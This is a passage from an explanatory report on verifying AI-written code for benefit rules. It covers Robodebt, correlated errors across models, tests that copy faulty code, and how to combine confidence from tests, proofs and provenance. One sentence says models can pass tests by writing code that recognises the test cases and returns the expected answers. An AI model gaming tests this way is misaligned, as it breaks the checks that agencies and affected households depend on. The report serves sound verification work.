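| Period that the rule requires | One month |
| Calculation | $18,000 ÷ 12 |

The source covers a year and the rule requires a monthly figure, so a computer could flag this fact before any payment goes out. The flag would give a caseworker a reason to ask for monthly payslips, which in this case would show six months at $3,000 and six at zero. It wouldn't prove that the figure is wrong, because the average is correct for someone with a steady salary.

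Without that check, the person would receive $5,400 over the year instead of $3,600. A shorter record containing only "$1,500, tax office" would have looked acceptable.

### Robodebt

The Australian government used averaging of this kind from 2015 to claim back benefits from people it suspected of hiding income. The scheme became known as Robodebt. In 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), published its report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) draws on that report to explain how the scheme worked:

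1. The benefits agency took a person's yearly employment income from tax office data.
2. It spread this total evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had reported correctly.
5. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

In household support, this procedure would turn a correct payment into a debt. The person with $18,000 is entitled to $600 in each month without earnings. An agency running a Robodebt-style check would assign them $1,500 of income in each of those six months, conclude that they should have received only $450, and demand back the $150 difference, for a total of $900. If the agency instead used averaging to set the benefit, it would overpay this person.

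The yearly totals came from employers' reports to the tax office, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. A total could therefore be correct and come from a genuine source, while the income calculated from it for a particular fortnight was wrong. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

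According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the inquiry found that the results were often inaccurate. In the preface, published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commissioner calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The agency had no record of what people earned each fortnight, so it left them to find the evidence, for periods as far back as the 2010–11 tax year.

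The method was also unlawful. The inquiry concluded that it didn't calculate income as Australia's Social Security Act required. A rule record for the averaging step would have needed to cite a clause of the Act that allowed it, and there wasn't one. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles to it.

Lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the office was given this advice and falsely told that it concerned a different proposal. The original instructions to the lawyers would have shown that this was false, but the Ombudsman didn't receive them. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme met its legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Legal advice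 is hard to interpret without the question the lawyers were asked, just as a model's output is hard to interpret without the prompt, so an agency should keep both the questions and the answers.

The agency resumed the scheme after the Ombudsman's report and stopped it only after the government's Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that aspects of the averaging broke the law. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims.

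Several of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern records. The commission wanted the departments to document the assumptions behind measures like Robodebt, including the sources of their data, and to check that they had properly documented every step of their data matching. It also recommended letting independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

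### When the links are in order and the rules are wrong

A citation can be genuine without supporting the rule. Suppose a model adds a condition that a household must have lived in the area for three months, and cites the first sentence of the household support text. That sentence contains nothing about residence, but an automatic check would accept the citation because the sentence exists, the version is current and the quotation is accurate.

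PROV lets people record that one thing derives from another but doesn't specify when that is true, so it can't settle whether a rule really came from its recorded source. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The painter used the paint while producing the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a model may have had a statute in its prompt but have taken a rule from somewhere else, such as a similar programme in its training data.

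Singhal and Breaux's 58.3% for cross-references suggests that a model's links can often be wrong, but it covers references from one provision to another, not links from a rule to the clause that justifies it. An agency can measure errors in those links itself by having a lawyer read each rule next to its cited clause, without the model's explanation, and decide whether the clause supports the rule. Household support has few enough links to check them all. For a large rule set, the lawyer can check a random sample and apply the formula for test passes. If all 59 links in a sample are supported, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsupported links is just under 5%. This assumes that the lawyer judges every link correctly, which the experiment with the law students gives some reason to doubt.

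A programmer can also cite the right clause and misread it. With fault 2, the code grants $500 for every member, yet its rule record can still link to the current version of the first sentence and quote the words "for each member after the first". A careful reader may notice the contradiction, but the record is complete. When a text has several defensible readings, a link to it doesn't show which one the code should use. The entry "no definition found" for "member" is still useful because it alerts the agency to fault 5.

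A change record can be complete even if the change introduced an error. If an editor mistakenly replaces "60 or over" with "over 60" and a reviewer approves the change, the record will still have the right names, dates and prompt. An auditor who checks only that every field is filled in will find nothing wrong.

Missing rules are harder to find, because a rule that nobody wrote has no link to inspect. With fault 3, every line of the code can have a sound link to its source even though no line sets the floor at zero. A reviewer can find a missing rule by starting from the source text and looking for the code that carries out each clause. For household support, the reviewer would find no code for the words "is never below zero", and the fault would be obvious.

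This check works only for the texts on the agency's list. The French exception for single-child families overseas is in a separate article. If an agency left that article off its list, it could match every listed clause to code and every line of code to a listed clause, and the code would still wrongly apply an income cap to those families.

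## When AI writes both the rules and the checks

Tests, invariants and source links can each find errors that the others miss, but they lose much of this value when the same AI model writes all of them. If the model misreads a clause, it may repeat the misreading in every check. The checks then pass because they contain the same mistake as the rules.

### How a misreading spreads

Suppose a model takes "plus $500 for each member after the first" to mean $500 for every member (fault 2 in household support), and an official then asks the same model for a test, an invariant and a source link.

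| Item | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Limit = 2,000 + 500 × *n* | Runs |
| Scenario test | One person aged 40, income $2,300: expected answer $210 | Passes |
| Invariant | A single person with countable income of at most $2,500 receives at least $150 | Proved |
| Source link | First sentence, current version, "plus $500 for each member after the first" | Quotation found |

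Nothing here fails, yet the 40-year-old should receive nothing.

With fault 4, the citation is wrong too. If the model uses the old text throughout, the code, test, invariant and citation all agree, and only the text's date would reveal the problem.

The tests can repeat a mistake in the code in two ways. If the model reads the code before writing the tests, it may copy the mistake. It may also misread the law in the same way both when writing the code and when writing the tests, because the wording is difficult or the model's training favours the wrong interpretation. Hiding the code prevents the copying but not the repeated misreading.

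### Separate programmers, same mistakes

People also repeat each other's mistakes. In N-version programming, an old method for making software more reliable, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. The method works best if the programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on a case doesn't make another's more likely.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their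 failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. If these 48 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of the million cases, but this happened on 429.

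The most common mistake was again geometric. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Voting still reduced the average number of failed cases, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Part of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some cases, averaging about 416 failures each, with none above 419. Such similar totals suggest that most of these groups contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which a vote of three can't correct.

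The missile program is a single task, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. On ordinary tests, an average of 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On tests with extreme or unusual inputs, the figure was 72%. This is a concern for household support, because faults 1 and 2 change payments only near a threshold.

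In the same study, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Models also share errors on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

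Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong, since the vote scored 84%, compared with about 75% for the average model, and beat 11 of the 15 models. But if 15 voters were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be correct on about 98% of questions. Shared errors probably explain much of the gap, although a few of the hardest questions were flawed or depended on documents the models didn't have.

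An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on general exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had made them.

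For programs, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, whereas two programs can fail the same test with different wrong results. An agency therefore can't assume that newer models will make shared errors either rarer or more common.

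### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

In the studies of programs and exam questions, the models worked separately. If a model sees faulty code before writing tests, it can copy the code's mistakes into the tests, which then miss more faults. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written and then asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Both figures would probably be higher for ordinary faults, because the experiment left out the easy ones.

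Adding the task description made hardly any difference once a model could see the code, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and checked its work, and 4,374 when it saw only the description, but the larger set found fewer faults.

The choice of cases doesn't seem to explain the difference. Tests written from the description detected the faulty behaviour more often than the others, even though in many cases they reached it less often. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that these tests had better expected answers. In household support, a model given the code with the faulty limit will probably write $210 as the expected answer for the 40-year-old, whereas a model given only the law might write a refusal.

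A test with a wrong expected answer can also make a fault harder to correct later. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They took 145 past changes to three scientific software projects and planted faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch. A model then wrote new tests from the faulty code.

Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Most of the others couldn't distinguish the faulty code from the correct code. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that accepted a fault still did so. Such a test fails when somebody corrects the fault, so a programmer who corrects the limit in household support will see the test that expects $210 fail, and may put the error back.

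Models can also satisfy tests without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

### Hiding the code

The simplest remedy is to keep the code away from whoever writes the tests. PolicyEngine (2025), which builds computer models of taxes and benefits, describes such a system in its code repository. One AI agent collects the official documents, a second writes tests from them, and a third writes the rules. The second and third agents never see each other's work, and a reviewer sees everything at the end.

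The design prevents either writer from copying the other. The repository has no measurements to support its claim of "unprecedented accuracy", so it shows how to separate the work but not how well the separation performs. Both writers use the same documents, so if the first agent collects the pre-amendment text, fault 4 will appear in both the rules and the tests. Both writers are also Claude agents, so they could misread the limit in the same way.

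Other studies support hiding the code, within limits. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had models write expected answers from plain-language requirements alone. The answers matched the requirements more closely than they matched the software being tested, although accuracy varied widely between models and bugs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a description of the intended behaviour only "might slightly help" and that people still have to check the expected answers. In the experiment where hiding the code raised detection from 14% to 25%, the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults.

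### Using a different model

A second model may have different habits, but it was probably trained on much of the same material. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. The correlation between models' errors was 0.26 across different families and 0.36 within a family, where 1 would mean identical errors.

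Pairing models from different families brought little practical benefit. When the two models came from different families, 8.9% of the false statements got past both, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With a second way of reading the judgements, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. A more accurate second model has fewer errors to share with the first, so accuracy is usually a better reason to choose it than a different maker.

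Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An assessor asks two models separately whether a single 40-year-old with $2,300 receives support, and then whether that person receives nothing. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. Of the false statements that both models accepted in their written answers, 30% to 78% came with a contradiction of this kind.

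However, a consistent misreading would pass. If both models use the faulty limit, they will output yes to the first question and no to the second, just as they would if the person really qualified.

### Using an existing calculator

An existing calculator usually has different authors, who may have fixed its worst errors after years of complaints. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) gives some idea of what an outside check can add. The researchers took AI-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that uses models to generate many of its tests, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

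Some groups plan to make outside checks routine. Rules Foundation (2026), a non-profit that wants to publish law as code, plans to run automatic tests, then "oracle checks", and then reviews by AI models. In software testing, an oracle is any source of expected answers, such as a calculator.

The calculator may still share the model's misreading of the law. The AI model may also have seen the calculator's code during training, in which case their agreement could be another form of copying. A new benefit usually has no calculator to compare against.

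### Asking a person who hasn't seen the AI's version

An expert who sees the program's answer of $210 first may accept it as plausible, much as some of the law students were ready to certify the faulty tax code. An agency can avoid this by collecting the expert's answer before showing the program's.

The expert should also look up the current law instead of relying on the file the model used, or both may work from the old definition of income. Even then, both are interpreting the same wording and can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did with no AI to copy from. For example, if the law doesn't define "member", the expert may guess the same meaning as the model without noticing that it is a guess.

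Experts are expensive, so an agency should ask them mainly about the cases most likely to reveal an error, such as those where separately written encodings give different answers.

### Nine encodings of the same law

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) developed a way to find such cases without a correct encoding to compare with. They had nine models from different companies encode ten provisions of EU law, on subjects such as data protection, unfair contract terms and AI. Each provision leads to a yes-or-no result, such as whether a practice is prohibited.

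The models wrote each encoding as a decision tree, in which conditions joined by "and" or "or" lead to the result. This produced 90 trees, which form 360 pairs in which both trees encode the same provision.

Two models may describe the same concept in different words or at different levels of detail, so Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the parts of the trees that express the same concept. For example, one tree might have a single condition for a request to erase data, while another lists the ways to make the request. The comparison then treats the request as a single yes-or-no fact and ignores the extra detail.

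A solver next looks for facts on which two trees give opposite results. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate this with an invented rule that personal data must be deleted if (a) its retention period has expired, (b) the person has requested erasure. The rule has neither "and" nor "or" between the conditions, so one tree requires both and the other requires only one. If there is a legal basis for keeping the data, the trees disagree whenever exactly one condition is met. The solver lists the combinations of facts that force a disagreement, leaving out facts that make no difference, until it has covered every case on which the trees differ.

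Claude Opus 4.6 then turns some of these combinations into short stories. In one, the retention period for a patient's hospital records expired last month, but the patient hasn't asked for erasure. A lawyer doesn't need to read either tree to say whether the hospital may keep the records.

The solver found as many as 58,283 combinations for a single pair, far too many for a lawyer to read. Vernie and Grabmair grouped the combinations that came from the same difference between trees. They kept the simplest from each group, with at most 25 per provision, which left 148 stories.

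### Similar trees, different decisions

About half of the pairs with enough matched structure to compare gave the same result in every case. The amount of matched structure hardly predicted the number of disagreements (rank correlation 0.09, where 0 means no relationship). Even in the quarter of pairs with the most matched structure, 58% disagreed on at least one case. In the Dutch permit experiment, too, the generated models resembled the official ones but often gave different answers. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that two encodings will make the same decisions because they have the same structure.

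One disagreement concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race. The article exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story for this case, a company sells police a system that infers race from people's faces, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets.

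Four models' trees allowed the system because they treated law enforcement as an exception of its own. Four others prohibited it because they also required the data to be lawfully acquired. The ninth model's tree didn't contain the condition on which the others split. Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about this exception, and Vernie and Grabmair take no side. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading.

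Another disagreement came from a plain mistake. A gym contract limits the gym's liability for injuries, and the models had to determine whether the customer individually negotiated that term. The manager made up the wording during the meeting, so the gym hadn't drafted it in advance, but the gym can't prove that the customer negotiated it. Kimi K2.5 counted a term as not negotiated only if the gym had drafted it in advance *and* couldn't prove negotiation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 required only one of these conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

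In the same example, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, although the law gives it only as one situation in which a term counts as non-negotiated. Comparing the two trees can't reveal this mistake because both contain it.

The matching step is the method's main weakness. Vernie and Grabmair chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it gave consistent matches when they ran it five times on each of three provisions, while two other models did not. But a model can make the same matching error every time, and they had no correct set of matches to check against. They inspected the results and found most of them accurate, but thought some unmatched concepts belonged together. A wrong match can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. They also didn't check whether the stories faithfully described the solver's cases.

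### Comparing two encodings of household support

The same approach can expose fault 5. Suppose one model's program counts lodgers as household members and another's doesn't. Each program starts from a list of the people at an address. A solver that handles amounts as well as yes-or-no facts looks for households to which the two programs pay different amounts. One result could be a 35-year-old adult with a household income of $2,300 and a lodger who has no income. The first program pays $210 and the second pays nothing.

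The solver can also find the full range of affected households. In the table, all the adults are under 60, and the lodger has no income.

| People at the address | Countable income for which the payments differ |
|---|---|
| One adult and a lodger under 60 | Above $2,000, up to $2,500 |
| One adult and a lodger aged 60 or over | Above $2,000, below $3,000 |
| Two adults and a lodger of any age | Above $2,500, below $3,000 |
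| Three or more adults and a lodger of any age | None |

A lawyer can settle every amount in these ranges at once by deciding whether a lodger is a member of the household. If the lodger has a job, the lawyer also has to decide whether the lodger's wages are part of the household's income.

This comparison works only because both programs start from the people at the address. If they took "number of members" as an input, Claude or any other matcher would probably treat it as the same concept in both programs. The solver would then find no difference, and whoever enters the number would have to decide whether to count lodgers.

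### When disagreement shows ambiguity

If all nine models counted lodgers as members, comparing their answers would reveal no disagreement to ask a lawyer about. Their agreement would show how models tend to interpret "member", perhaps because similar programmes in their training data include lodgers. But the agency or a court could still decide that lodgers are not members.

Disagreement between the models is more useful, but it doesn't always mean the law is ambiguous. A reviewer should first compare the models' plain-language versions of the rule. If both say "60 or over" but the programs treat a 60-year-old differently, one of the programs is wrong.

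If the plain-language versions also differ, the reviewer should check whether the wording excludes one of them. Two models' versions might differ on a single 40-year-old with $2,300 because one grants $500 for the first member. The words "after the first" exclude that reading, so the agency can correct the error without a policy decision.

The answer may also be in another document. Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each article, without related articles, official guidance or court decisions, so some of the disagreements they found might disappear with more context. If a separate regulation excluded lodgers from "member", the models would not have been given part of the source text.

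A disagreement shows ambiguity when more than one reading still fits after these checks. The lodger case is ambiguous as long as no other source defines "member". The dispute over Article 5 is probably ambiguous too, since people who have studied the exception still disagree about it. In such cases, someone with the authority to settle the question has to choose a reading.

The number of models on each side is a poor guide to which reading is right. In the gym example, the lone model was wrong, but a lone model can also find a reading that the others missed. When every model agrees on a term that the law leaves undefined, an agency can prompt one of them to write the best case for the opposite reading and have a lawyer judge it. For lodgers, the argument might be that someone who pays rent and buys their own food isn't part of the household.

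## Combining the evidence into a level of confidence

Together, tests, invariants and provenance can expose all six faults in household support. Most of the successes in the table below depend on a condition that an assessor could easily fail to meet.

| Fault | Scenario tests | Invariants | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Over 60" in place of "60 or over" | Caught by a household over the income limit whose oldest member is exactly 60 | Missed, unless one restates the age exemption | Caught if a reader compares the code with the clause |
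| 2. $500 allowed for every member, including the first | Caught by one or two people under 60 just over the limit, if the expected answer comes from a correct reading | Missed, unless one restates the limit | Caught if a reader notices "after the first" in the quoted clause |
| 3. No floor at zero | Caught by a household that qualifies with more than $3,000 | Caught by the range from $0 to $600 | Caught if a reviewer looks for the code behind every clause |
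| 4. Definition of income from before the amendment | Caught by a household with child-care costs, if the expected answer uses the current text | Caught by the fourth invariant, if its author used the current text | Caught by the version dates |
| 5. No one has settled whether a lodger is a "member" | No expected answer exists, and trying to write one exposes the gap | Missed | The entry "no definition found" exposes the gap |
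| 6. Yearly income spread evenly over the months | Missed, unless the test starts from monthly earnings | Missed | Caught by comparing the period of the source with the period the rule requires |

Invariants catch the fewest faults of the three, even though a proof is the firmest result any of them can give. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, ranks the ways a proof about software can mislead. The main danger is that someone translated the requirements into logic incorrectly. The second is that the proof did not cover part of the program, and a faulty solver is a distant third. The Cedar experiment fits this ranking because all 19 wrong rule sets that passed their proofs did so through wrong checks, which a second solver would also have approved.

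The number of checks a rule passes is a poor measure of confidence, because a single misreading can get past tests, invariants and provenance alike. An assessor also needs to know which link each check applies to, and whether the checks could all be wrong for the same reason.

### One link or several

An assessor's confidence in a claim is the probability they assign to it being true, and their doubt is one minus that probability. Several checks on the same link can reduce the doubt about it, but doubts about different links accumulate because a correct decision normally needs all four links to hold. The percentages in this part are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

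Take the reading of the income limit. A lawyer compares the plain-language rule with the clause, an expert works out expected answers from the law, and a programmer compares the results with an older calculator. Assume that any one of these checks, if it is sound, is enough to show that the reading is right. The assessor gives the lawyer's comparison a 10% chance of being unsound, the expert's answers 20% and the calculator 30%. The reading can then be wrong only if all three checks are unsound, and the chance of that depends on how their errors are related:

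- If the errors are independent, the doubt is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%.
- If the expert and the calculator are wrong whenever the lawyer is, they add nothing, and the doubt stays at 10%.
- If there is a 5% chance that all three share one misreading, and their errors are otherwise independent, the doubt is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006, or about 5.6%.

In the last case, the shared misreading accounts for nine-tenths of the doubt. A fourth check as good as the lawyer's, but open to the same misreading, would reduce the doubt only to 5.1%, while halving the chance of the misreading would reduce it to 3.1%. Since AI models often make the same mistakes, an agency usually gains more from a check with a different source of error than from another of the same kind.

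Now suppose the assessor is 95% confident in the source text, 90% in the reading, 99% in the encoding and 90% in the facts of a case. If the four are independent, the confidence that all of them hold is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.76

The assessor can add the doubts without assuming that the errors are independent. The total is 5% + 10% + 1% + 10% = 26%, so the confidence is at least 74%. It can't exceed 90%, the confidence in the weakest links. The chance of a correct payment may be slightly higher, because a decision can also be right by luck.

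The lawyer's comparison alone gives 90% confidence in the reading. Adding the other two checks, with their 5% chance of a shared misreading, cuts the doubt about the reading from 10% to 5.6% and raises total confidence from 76% to 80%. Complete certainty about the reading would raise the total only to 85%. Removing the last 1% of doubt about the encoding, where solvers help most, would add less than one point to the original 76%. Halving the doubt about the facts would add four points, so this agency should spend its next week on payslips.

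The 76% applies to one decision and doesn't predict what share of households will get the right amount. A 10% doubt about the facts may mean that about one household in ten has a wrong income on file. A 10% doubt about the reading means the reading is either right or wrong for everyone it affects, and the assessor doesn't know which. Rushby calls the first kind uncertainty "in the world" and the second uncertainty "about the world". More evidence about the law can reduce the second kind, but it won't make any household's income record more accurate.

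### Choosing the rule for combining doubts

Safety engineers often set out their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain how to work out confidence in the top claim from confidence in the claims and evidence below it. They used to multiply the confidences, or add the doubts, at every step. They no longer recommend this in general, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low and hardly depended on what the argument was.

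In their new method, the calculation depends on why the argument needs several claims. The table shows the result of each rule for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
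| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, taking each confidence on the assumption that the earlier claims hold (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Weighted average (here with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
| All support the same conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing | Take the highest | 90% |
| All support the same conclusion independently | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

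The result ranges from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of combination rule can matter far more than a change of a few points in any estimate.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the last rule with a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which is code that can never run. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough to count as independent. Multiplying by this 90% lowers the confidence to about 89.5%.

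The 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone because the multiplication counts confidence as zero in the cases where the methods turn out not to be independent, although the test results would still be worth something. A less severe calculation uses the better method's 95% in those cases, which gives 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99%. The 89.5% is a cautious lower figure and doesn't mean that the static analysis did harm.

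When a better check already covers everything a weaker one does, Bloomfield and Rushby call the weaker check contained, and the combined confidence is that of the better check. They see little use for such arguments, but the rule gives a safe minimum when an assessor can't justify independence. The gap between this rule and the one for independent checks is widest when each check is weak. Two checks with 49% confidence each give 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

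For partitioned claims, which each cover a separate part of the problem, the overall confidence is a weighted average. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in how the system handles these parts give an average of 90.5%. For household support, the parts could be small households, large households and households with lodgers, weighted by how common they are. The average would be the confidence that a randomly chosen household gets the right amount. The confidence that the rules are right for *every* household is much lower, because all three parts have to be right. If they are independent, it is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%.

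The four links fit the rule for claims that build on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the rule with a claim from an AI safety study, that an operator will withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. The operator has to detect a new kind of attack (48%), then revise the safety case (81%), then take the system offline (56%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 22%. The product is exact without assuming independence, because each figure is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. An assessor of household support can do the same by asking how likely the reading is to be right *given the right source text*, and how likely the encoding is to be right *given that reading*. If the figures are obtained this way, the 76% is exact too.

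### Tests and proofs that share a weakness

Passing tests leave two kinds of doubt. The sample may have been too small to include a failure, and the assumptions behind the tests may be false, for example because the expected answers are wrong. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives an example in which 4,603 passes leave a 1% doubt that a program fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If the assessor is only 99% sure of the assumptions, the total doubt rises to about 2%. More tests can reduce the doubt about the sample, but they can't bring the total below the 1% doubt about the assumptions.

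A second argument with different assumptions can raise confidence. In another of their examples, tests leave a 10% doubt because the sample is small, and there is a further 10% chance that the tests' assumptions are false, so testing alone gives 81% confidence (0.9 × 0.9). A proof that the program matches its specification gives 90%, because there is a 10% chance that the specification doesn't capture what people need. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the probability that both arguments fail is 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.019. The claim can be false only if both fail, so the combined confidence is 98.1%.

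Two arguments of the same kind help less. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine two test-based arguments that each give 81% confidence, cautiously assuming that two sound arguments justify no more confidence than one. With a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, it stays at 81%.

The 98.1% figure also requires a proof that covers everything the program does. The five invariants for household support cover much less, since code with fault 1 or 2 satisfies all of them. To get the full benefit, an agency would need a complete formal specification of the rules, and whoever wrote it could misread the law as easily as the programmer could.

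The assumptions of tests and proofs are often related, because people tend to derive expected answers and specifications from the same document. Littlewood and Wright, who did the 4,602-test calculation, later studied this problem in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). They built a Bayesian belief network, a model that links uncertain statements by the probability of each one given the others. The network covers the program's failure rate, whether the specification and the expected answers are correct, and the results of testing and verification. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the pessimistic option, so they assumed that every test passes if the expected answers are wrong and that verification always succeeds if the specification is wrong.

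The claim is again that the program fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. After 4,602 passes and a successful verification, how much doubt remains depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand.

| Prior beliefs | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Second setting | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |

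The first setting is more favourable than it looks. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and that of the expected answers as positively related, but the probabilities they list make them negatively related. The expected answers have a 29% chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong and a 62% chance if it is right, so testing is most reliable when verification fails. Changing these chances to 71% and 38%, which makes the relation positive, raises the combined doubt from 4.5% to about 9.1% under their formula.

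In the second setting, the expected answers have a 50% chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong, and a 12.5% chance otherwise. This is closer to what an agency should expect when the answers and the specification come from the same reading of the law. Verification then removes little of the doubt that remains after testing.

A third calculation isolates the effect. It assumes that the specification has an 80% chance of being right and that verification makes no mistakes when it is. If the other 20% all goes to "only the specification is wrong", the doubt after both checks is 0.022%. If it all goes to "both are wrong", the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, even though the chance of a wrong specification is the same. In household support, a specification that omits "after the first" does little harm if the tester worked out the expected answers correctly from the law, because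 the tests then catch the error. If the tester worked from the specification instead, neither check catches it.

Bloomfield and Rushby explore a possible remedy with a similar network, using numbers they describe as "plucked from the air". In their network, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the expected answers are unreliable. The figure falls to 13% if the specification must first pass a review of how easily people can test against it. The household support specification would fail such a review because testers can't work out the expected answer for a lodger from the word "member".

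### How flawless results can lower confidence

In some settings of Littlewood and Wright's model, a perfect test run makes the assessor less confident. In one example, 17,921 tests all pass, and confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 cases drops from 99.6% to 66.8%.

The assessor begins almost certain that the specification and the expected answers are right. They believe the program is good but very unlikely to be perfect, with a failure rate of around 1 in 2,500. Such a program should fail about seven times in 17,921 tests. A run without any failures has a probability of only about 0.7% if the assessor is right, but it is certain if the expected answers are wrong, because the model includes the assumption that every test then passes.

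The flawless run therefore raises the probability of the second explanation, that both the specification and the expected answers are wrong, from 0.4% to 33%. The assessor also believes that a program built to a wrong specification would fail about a third of the time, so confidence in the program falls.

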